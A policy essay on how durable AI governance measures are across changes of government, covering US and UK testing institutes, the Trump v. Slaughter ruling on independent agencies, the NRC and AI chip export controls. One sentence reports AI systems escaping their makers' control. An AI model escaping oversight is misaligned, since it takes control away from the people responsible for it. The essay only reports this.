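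The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review it. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote, "We can’t have secret, voluntary rules" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

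CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text by September 10. A coalition of groups from the left and the right had asked for it. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) pointed out that the preview had mostly left out open-source developers, which gave the large companies a head start in meeting the rules. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

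That label may fit even though the scheme is voluntary, because the government had already shown that it could restrict a company's models. In June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took both off the market. It let them back only after working with Anthropic to tighten their security. OpenAI then worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google provided one of its models ahead of release that month. Perhaps both would have done so anyway, since OpenAI had a testing agreement from 2024 and Google had signed one in May. Still, a company deciding whether to volunteer its next model has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

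In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact. His administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

### The American centre in late 2026

The body that does the unclassified testing has repeatedly changed directors this year and has a new name. Its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). On September 29 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre accordingly became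 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years.

The centre's funding has hardly changed. Congress allowed the original institute up to $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year, and the centre's allocation in November 2026 was $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Meanwhile, the number of companies with testing agreements rose from two to at least five. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

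Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear political staff will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and funding. Both could happen, and either way the centre's standing would depend more on who is president.

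The same report found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped. The halt was partial and temporary. By early December NIST listed an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, along with guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. It was also inviting comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. The listed evaluations that name a developer mostly concern two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Those reports may be useful, but publishing them does an American administration no political harm.

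The centre also works on risks other than hacking. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* mission page commits it to addressing "demonstrable risks", with biological and chemical weapons among the examples. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with the centre, about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions and found that they usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the idea for the partnership dated from the institute's first months, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. The partnership was announced in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office, and the institute had been renamed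 twice by the time it produced its first result. The test would still exist if a future government cancelled the partnership.

### The British institute and the promised bill

Britain changed government in the opposite direction. Rishi Sunak's Conservatives founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce to which they had committed £100 million. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

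Four months later, Lutnick took "safety" out of the American institute's name and made his own complaint about censorship. A centre-left government and a Republican one had now made nearly the same change, so the American right taking office cannot by itself explain the move towards security.

The British institute had far more resources. It had a little over 30 technical staff in May 2024, shortly before the election, and more than 100 in 2025. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $80 million a year for Britain. The British institute continued its research on how people might lose control of AI systems after it was renamed. The two institutes have also kept working together, and NIST lists joint tests under both their old and later names.

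Sunak had set up the institute inside a government department rather than by an act of Parliament, so Labour could have closed it without a vote, but kept it because the new ministers wanted it. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised to go further, with "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. That July the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. Kyle said in November 2024 that a law would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and give the institute independence from ministers.

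The government had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025, and the plan to give the institute legal backing had stalled under the party that proposed it. The institute depended only on ministers' goodwill, but it had more staff after the change of governing party than before.

### Visible danger or a weaker policy

American testing probably survived 2025 for mundane reasons. The institute cost $10 million, could not force a company to do anything, and could examine Chinese models as well as American ones. Industry also liked it, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed the emphasis on voluntary testing and urged the administration to see that the centre had enough resources. Another explanation is that the danger became too obvious to ignore. The timing supports this for 2026, when concern about Mythos preceded the new order, but not for 2025,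 because Lutnick decided to keep the institute eleven months before the White House changed direction, while complaining about regulation.

Visible danger also seems to protect only testing for that danger. Mythos alarmed officials because it could hack, and the order covers hacking. Nothing has yet caused comparable alarm about an engineered pandemic. If governments test for each risk only after a model has demonstrated it, they will start too late to prevent the catastrophes that give them no second chance.

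The other explanation is that testing survived only in a weaker form. This is clearly true of the law in the United States, where companies are now invited to cooperate rather than required to report, and the list of risks is shorter. It is less clear in practice. Trump's government has testing agreements with more companies than Biden's had, and it has forced a company to withdraw a frontier model, which Biden's never did. But no rule would make it do the same next time. An official used export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, and another could decline to use them on a more dangerous model in 2027.

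Britain's experience suggests that the American weakness was a choice. Britain's institute also took on a security label, yet it gained staff and kept a broader programme. But neither country has made testing a lasting legal duty for developers. The American president who takes office in January 2029 could revoke Trump's order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. The new president could also leave the order in place but stop asking companies for their models, and because the framework is secret, outsiders might not notice for some time.

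## Independent regulators and the president's power to dismiss

The American and British testing institutes both belong to government departments, so whoever runs the government can redirect them. Plans to license AI companies have often relied on a body that is harder to redirect. The framework by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, for example, called for an "independent oversight body". In American law, an independent agency has usually meant one whose leaders the president can dismiss for reasons such as neglecting their duties, but not for refusing a licence that the White House wanted. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) struck down that limit on dismissals for one agency, on reasoning that covers nearly every federal agency that regulates companies.

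### Why governments break strict promises

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can abandon a good policy even if it stays in office and its aims never change. Their paper, *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gives the example of building on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, so it says it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the cost, and the government pays. People expect this, so they build. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because it is the best plan today but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

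AI licensing could fail in the same way. Suppose a new model would bring a country benefits worth 5, and making it safe would cost the developer 1. Releasing it without the safety work would cause an expected harm of 3, mostly to people other than the developer. The government announces that it will refuse to license an unsafe model. If the developer believes this and does the work, the country gains 4. But if the developer has already built an unsafe model, the country gains 2 by licensing it and nothing by refusing, so the government licenses it. A developer who foresees this skips the safety work, and the country gains 2 instead of 4.

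A regulator whose only job was to prevent harm would refuse to approve an unsafe model. A developer who knew this would do the safety work, so the regulator would never have to refuse. Elections add a further problem, since a new government may care more about the model's benefits or worry less about its harm.

The example works only because the harm is smaller than the benefit. A government that expected a harm of 10 would refuse the model on its own. With catastrophic risks, the bigger danger may be that the government badly underestimates the harm, and an independent agency helps with that only if its estimates are better.

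### The evidence from central banks

Independent central banks are the standard remedy for time inconsistency. Governments benefit from cheap credit in the short run, especially before elections, so few people believe their promises to keep inflation low. Many governments have therefore handed control of interest rates to central bankers they cannot easily dismiss.

The practice is much older than the theory. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Continental Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that it had to "tie its own hands" by giving a bank the power to create money. Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors to run the First Bank of the United States, founded in 1791, so it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

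Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, with no apparent loss of growth or rise in unemployment. Independence may not have caused the low inflation, because, as the economist Adam Posen argued, a financial industry strongly opposed to inflation could produce both. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence went with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where inflation was more closely related to how often central bank governors lost their jobs. This suggests that legal protection does little if governments ignore it.

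An AI regulator would also lack two advantages that central banks have. Inflation figures come out every month, so everyone can see when a central bank fails, whereas a licensing agency that prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to point to. And central banks have powerful supporters in finance, while the richest AI companies would often oppose their regulator.

Independence can make an institution a target. President Andrew Jackson detested the Second Bank of the United States, which he could not control, and in 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend its charter. Because the charter had an expiry date, he could end the bank without repealing anything. Congress did not create another central bank until 1913.

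### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The law allowed the president to dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump cited none of these grounds and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the same clause after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a conservative commissioner.

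On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one person, the president, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws and can answer to voters for their actions only if he can remove them. Roberts relied heavily on a debate in 1789, when the first Congress accepted that the president could dismiss the heads of departments. The justices in 1935 had described the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies are all executive work, as is anything else an agency does to apply a law to private parties. An agency that decided whether OpenAI could release a model would plainly be doing executive work under that definition.

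Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and presidents had been creating independent agencies for about 140 years. She argued that government also needs continuity and impartiality, and that other safeguards fail without removal protection. The law limits each party to three of the FTC's five seats, for example, but a president can get round the limit by dismissing everyone from the other party. When she wrote, the commission had two members left, both Republicans.

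Sotomayor also acknowledged that the FTC's priorities had shifted under George W. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden, since presidents choose the chair and influence the budget. Removal protection slowed policy changes but never prevented them. Even so, Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says that businesses had counted on fairly stable priorities at independent agencies whichever party held the White House. In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Gibson Dunn, another law firm, expects policy to become more volatile from one administration to the next.

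That volatility could sometimes help AI safety. A president who took office in 2029 promising stricter rules could replace lax commissioners at once. Under the old law, those commissioners could have stayed for years, because removal protection covers the previous president's appointees whether they are good or bad.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but doubted that Congress would have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress granted those powers by simple majorities, but taking them back could require two-thirds of both chambers, because a president would probably veto the bill. Members of Congress who distrust future presidents may therefore hesitate to create a strong AI agency.

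### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day, by five votes to four. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations of mortgage fraud. She would have been the first governor to be dismissed in the central bank's 111 years. The Court let her stay while her lawsuit continued, because Trump had not given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to answer it. It did not decide whether he had good cause.

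Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, held that the Federal Reserve's removal protection is constitutional because the founders had kept the First Bank out of the president's control and their successors did the same with the Second. The exception is safer than the close vote suggests, because only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the protection was unconstitutional. The other three dissenters objected mainly to how the Court had handled the case. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should be protected from political interference.

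No AI regulator has a predecessor dating from 1791, as the Federal Reserve does, and Congress probably cannot avoid this problem by having the Federal Reserve license AI. In a footnote, Roberts declined to suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

*Slaughter* leaves Congress more room to protect bodies that only investigate and inform. Congress might be able to protect an office that tested models and published the results, as long as someone else decided on licences. Even that is uncertain, because Sotomayor counted the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, among the agencies at risk.

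### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The closest American precedent for an AI licensing agency is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 separated the two jobs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026). The new commission took over safety standards and licences, and the Department of Energy now handles promotion. The act also limits each party to three of the five commissioners, as Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission NRC Enters 2026 Poised for* (2026) notes.

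*How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes how Trump took control of the commission well before the Court said that he could. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules for White House review, with the president settling any disagreement. That May, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations "wholesale" and set 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, by email.

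Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

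By early 2026 the NRC had gone from a 3–2 Democratic majority to a 3–2 Republican one and had lost more than a tenth of its staff. Three serving officials told Camacho that the commission made major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House. An agency that promotes nuclear power was again influencing the agency that regulates it, which Congress had tried to prevent in 1974.

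White House control also slowed some decisions. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but it was still under White House review the following February. The public sees a draft only after the commission and the White House have agreed on it, so outsiders cannot tell what the White House changed.

In October 2026 the NRC finished its first major change to reactor rules under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). Companies may support their applications with test data from reactors sponsored by the energy and war departments, though they must still meet the NRC's own requirements. In November the commission announced that its independent safety committee would concentrate on new or safety-significant issues, partly to help meet the order's deadlines, as Newsroom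 America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported. Congress created that committee by statute, so the NRC could narrow its work but not abolish it.

None of this proves that reactors have become less safe. The Regulatory Review argues that accidents are now more likely unless companies, insurers and Congress do more to prevent them, but that is a forecast. Nor did the pressure for speed come only from Trump. In 2024, under Biden, Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to regulate more efficiently. The more useful lesson for AI licensing is that a determined president brought the NRC under his control in about a year, despite its founding statute, bipartisan seats and half a century of custom.

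### What could still protect an AI regulator

Trump's June 2026 order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the Institute for Law & AI says a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes any such law as unlikely to pass while Trump is in office, although a crisis could change that.

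If the law did pass, the agency could be independent of the industry but probably not of the president. Writing removal protection into the law anyway would be risky. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court did not decide whether the rest of the FTC's statute can stand without the clause it struck down, and AI companies could raise the same question about a new agency. The agency's designers would need to protect its independence in other ways.

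A duty written into statute can bind an agency even when the president can dismiss its head. The commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration has never had removal protection, but since 1962 the law has required substantial evidence that a drug works before the agency approves it, and a president cannot waive that requirement by dismissing the commissioner. An AI law could likewise require a model to pass specified tests. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear laws, which makes it harder for a president to have an agency remove a duty by reinterpreting the law. Judges can easily see that an agency skipped a required test, but they are poorly placed to assess the test's quality. Their rulings may also come too late if a developer has already published the model. Tests that Congress writes into law will also go out of date, just as compute thresholds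 do.

Courts can order an agency to issue a rule by the date a statute sets. For licences, though, a deadline mostly creates pressure to approve, as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The default when the agency does nothing matters more. If companies may release a model unless the agency objects, a president can let every model through by leaving the agency's posts empty, whereas a rule that companies must first get a licence would block releases while the posts are vacant.

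The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote. If a commission had five seats and needed four votes to grant a licence, a president's three appointees could not grant one alone. The president could still dismiss the other two members and leave their seats empty, as Trump did at the FTC, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). But then the commission could not license anything, and the companies would press the president to fill the seats. The weakness of this design is enforcement, because a friendly administration might not punish a company that released a model without a licence.

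**Private lawsuits.** The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters when the government does not, and an AI law could let them sue AI companies in the same way. However, federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, which is difficult before a catastrophe happens and easier afterward. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, plans a bill to clarify that companies can be liable when their AI systems act harmfully. The Institute for Law & AI recommends strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. Nuclear operators already have to carry private insurance, and whoever is president, insurers can charge careless companies more. But neither insurers nor AI companies could pay for the worst outcomes.

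The Federal Reserve does not depend on Congress for its budget. It funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so the Bureau does not need an annual vote either. This separate funding did not protect the Bureau from the president. In February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had chosen, declined to request the next payment.

**People outside the president's control.** Trahan also wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards. If these experts worked outside the government, no president could dismiss them, though officials would still have to act on their findings. Federal staff have less protection from dismissal. *Slaughter* left open how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials, and Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule had already made employees in tens of thousands more federal positions easier to dismiss. A president cannot dismiss state regulators,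 who answer to their own governors and legislatures. A California licensing agency would have OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in its state, though federal law could still preempt its rules.

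## Export controls on AI chips

American controls on chip sales to China have none of the legal protections that reformers want for an AI regulator. The Commerce Department runs them, and the president can dismiss its head at any time. The controls have still survived two changes of party in the White House, although the government has both tightened and loosened the limits, sometimes within months under the same president.

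### Rules under Trump, Biden and Trump again

The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in August 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. The act has no expiry date. The previous export law had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had used emergency powers to keep its rules in force.

In May 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies cannot supply without a licence. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, and it added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to the list.

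President Biden kept both companies on the list, and on October 7, 2022, his administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to anyone in China. A chip's score was the number of trillions of operations it could perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scored 4,992. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links but computed about as fast as the company's best chip, and sold it in China without a licence.

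Commerce closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the condition about links and added a limit on processing power per square millimetre, to stop buyers getting round the rule with many smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under a lower threshold of 2,400.

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for 18 close partners and caps for most other countries. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, so few had any stake in saving it when Trump's Commerce Department announced on May 13 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

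Trump's officials left the framework of 2022 and 2023 in place but kept changing what they would license. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how they halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent. A January 2026 rule let officials consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000, more than four times the original threshold.

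| Nvidia chip | Score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | No licence needed until August 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025; licences available again from mid-2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Licences available since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | About 36,000 | Not allowed |

The H200 has the same performance score as the H800, which Biden banned in 2023, and it has more memory and faster links. Even the first version of Biden's export rules would have blocked it.

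### How one law allows both

The Export Control Reform Act directs the president to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security. It sets no threshold for chips, so officials decide which exports meet that description. The Commerce Department can also act fast by imposing a licence requirement in a letter to a single company, as it did with Nvidia over the A100 in August 2022 and the H20 in April 2025.

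This discretion probably helped the system last, because a president who thought the limits too strict or too loose could change them without repealing the law. But it also let presidents bargain with the limits. Even before the act passed, Trump ended a ban that threatened to put the Chinese telecoms company ZTE out of business, after Xi Jinping appealed to him. In September 2025 Commerce extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities, then suspended the change six weeks later as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

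The act contains few firm prohibitions, and they have not constrained the president much. It forbids the government to charge a fee for a licence application, which made the 15 percent deal legally doubtful. To collect its share on the H200, the administration instead put a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States from Taiwan.

A duty to share information has worked better. In November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under the act to publish the administration's licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and Commerce had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as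 Chinese military companies. These decisions were made under a president of Mast's own party. The Democrats who take over the committees in January will have the same powers to publish such records.

Chip export controls have been through only two changes of party, so it is hard to tell how much party matters. Trump's second administration went from blocking the H20 to licensing the H200 in nine months, which suggests that a president's dealings with Beijing matter at least as much as party. But the largest relaxation followed a change of party, and a Democratic administration might never have made it.

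### Limits in the defence bill

Congress has tried for two years to take away some of this discretion. In 2025 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China. The House version had no such provision, and negotiators dropped the measure that December. The law firm WilmerHale expected Congress to return to the AI provisions it had left out (*What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025).

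The defence bill is the obvious place for export controls on AI chips. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) points out that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened in defence bills. Darrell West of Brookings says in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump can hardly veto the bill because he wants more defence spending and money for the Iran war.

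In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control bills to the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called the move a new escalation in the rivalry with China. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies lobbied the administration to remove or soften the bills. In November, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led more Republicans to support tighter controls.

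Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the three bills as they stood on December 4:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
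- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, after giving allies 150 days to tighten their own rules.

Leaders of both chambers had agreed to include all three, but they also needed the consent of Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls in the Senate as Mast's committee does in the House. Scott agreed on December 3. The resulting text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. It would make Commerce refuse all licences to sell the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения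 на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). It would also cap shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume shipped to US users.

The fate of the machinery bill is less clear. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published the same day, reported that the bill might be delayed to the next year. None of the limits was law by December 9, because the defence bill still needed votes in both chambers and Trump's signature. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, had told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65 percent.

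If the bill passes, it will bind this president more than the next one. An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 could end in June 2028, seven months before a new presidential term. The cap resembles one that Commerce already applies to H200 licences, so it would mainly stop officials from loosening that condition. The cap also rises with American sales, so if American users bought four million of the chips, China could buy two million.

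The 30-day review is a weak check. Congress has long had a similar power over arms sales and has never used it to stop one, because the president can veto a resolution blocking the sale. A law ordering officials to refuse licences is much stronger, since a later president would have to break it or persuade Congress to change it. But its strength would depend heavily on how much freedom officials had to define the most advanced chips.

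### The machines that make the chips

China's chipmakers depend on foreign machines, above all those of the Dutch company ASML. It is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping one to China in 2019 and has allowed none since. The Biden administration persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict some less advanced machines as well, and both had rules in force by September 2023.

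These controls have lasted through changes of government in Washington, The Hague and Tokyo. A new American president cannot lift a Dutch restriction by executive order, so the shared policy has some protection that chip rules lack. But each ally can also decide to stop helping. The MATCH Act is meant to solve this with the threat of applying American rules to foreign companies whose governments don't tighten their own. That threat may erode some of the goodwill that made the earlier deals possible.

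The Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In December its trade minister planned a trip to Washington to lobby against the bill, according to a Reuters report cited in a Chinese state newspaper (Chu, 2026, *Dutch lobbying against MATCH Act shows pushback on US long-arm jurisdiction*). *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. Negotiators have since softened the bill, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

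Servicing gives governments some influence over lithography machines after a sale. The machines need spare parts and expert maintenance, and without them a factory's output eventually falls. Governments don't have this influence over chips, which need no servicing from their maker.

### What China has been able to get

Approved sales are a poor guide to how many chips China received, because Beijing has its own reasons to refuse them. In August 2025, weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter, according to Faisal.

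The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that federal investigators were looking into rerouted chips and that Commerce had restricted seven Asian companies. Mast's committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its licensed sales.

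Beijing was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry in 2014, years before the first American restrictions. Critics argue that the controls pushed China to build its own chips, and they may have sped up that effort. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Commerce Department later approved the sale of more than four times as many chips from Nvidia and AMD, most of them better than Huawei's. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

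### Chips that have already shipped

DeepSeek also shows that a gap in the rules can matter long after it closes. The company trained its V3 model, released in December 2024 and a rival to leading American models, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia could sell that chip to China for only about a year, and sales had been banned for 14 months when V3 came out. Chip sales are hard to reverse because a new government that stops further shipments still cannot recall the chips already delivered.

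The chips that Commerce has approved would matter far more. If all 879,000 were H200s running at 40 percent of their top speed, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days. That amount triggered reporting under Biden's order on AI. But many of the chips may never ship, and competing companies would own the rest.

Whether a later government could recover from such a relaxation depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep the United States ahead of China, the damage fades. Suppose China bought chips equal to 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and then could buy no more, while the world total doubled every year. After three years, those chips would make up just over 1 percent of the total. But if the aim is to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, China's share is irrelevant and the damage could be permanent. The old chips still perform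 as many operations as before, and better algorithms let their owners do more with each operation.

### Controls built into chips

Building controls into the chips is one way to keep some influence over them after a sale. The simplest control is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, a reply that fast would show that the chip is not in Hong Kong, since a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

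A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply. Without a way to speed up the reply, they cannot make it seem nearer. The location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and replies from another place. It also cannot find a chip that its owner has disconnected, although the lack of a reply would at least give inspectors a reason to visit.

Nvidia already has software that can do part of this work. In late November 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. A new president could not revoke this requirement because it is company policy, but Nvidia could drop it once Congress lost interest.

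A location feature in the hardware would outlast the government that ordered it, but the checks might not. Somebody has to run the servers, keep the list of keys and investigate chips that fail to respond. A president who opposed the policy could stop all of that without changing the chips. The next president could restart the checks and soon locate the chips that had stayed online. A lapse in tracking would therefore do less damage than a lapse in sales limits, as long as manufacturers kept installing the feature in the meantime. Older chips without it would stay in use for years under any president.

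A stricter design would make the chip stop working unless it received a new digital licence every few months. If a government neglected the system, the chips would shut down, and their owners would press the government to start issuing licences again. No government has required such chips. They would also give whoever held the keys used to sign licences the power to switch off other countries' data centres, and buyers are wary even of weaker controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained tracking and remote shutdown features, which the company denied. A president who wanted to end the scheme could do so without changing the hardware, by having officials issue every chip a licence that never expired.

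## AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

The US president decides how strictly to control chip exports, but he cannot repeal state or EU laws. California, New York and the European Union have each put legal duties on companies that develop frontier models. If one of these laws were repealed, developers would still have similar duties under the other two. No change of party has ended any of the laws so far, but all three have been cut back or partly postponed, mostly in bargaining among politicians who supported AI regulation in principle.

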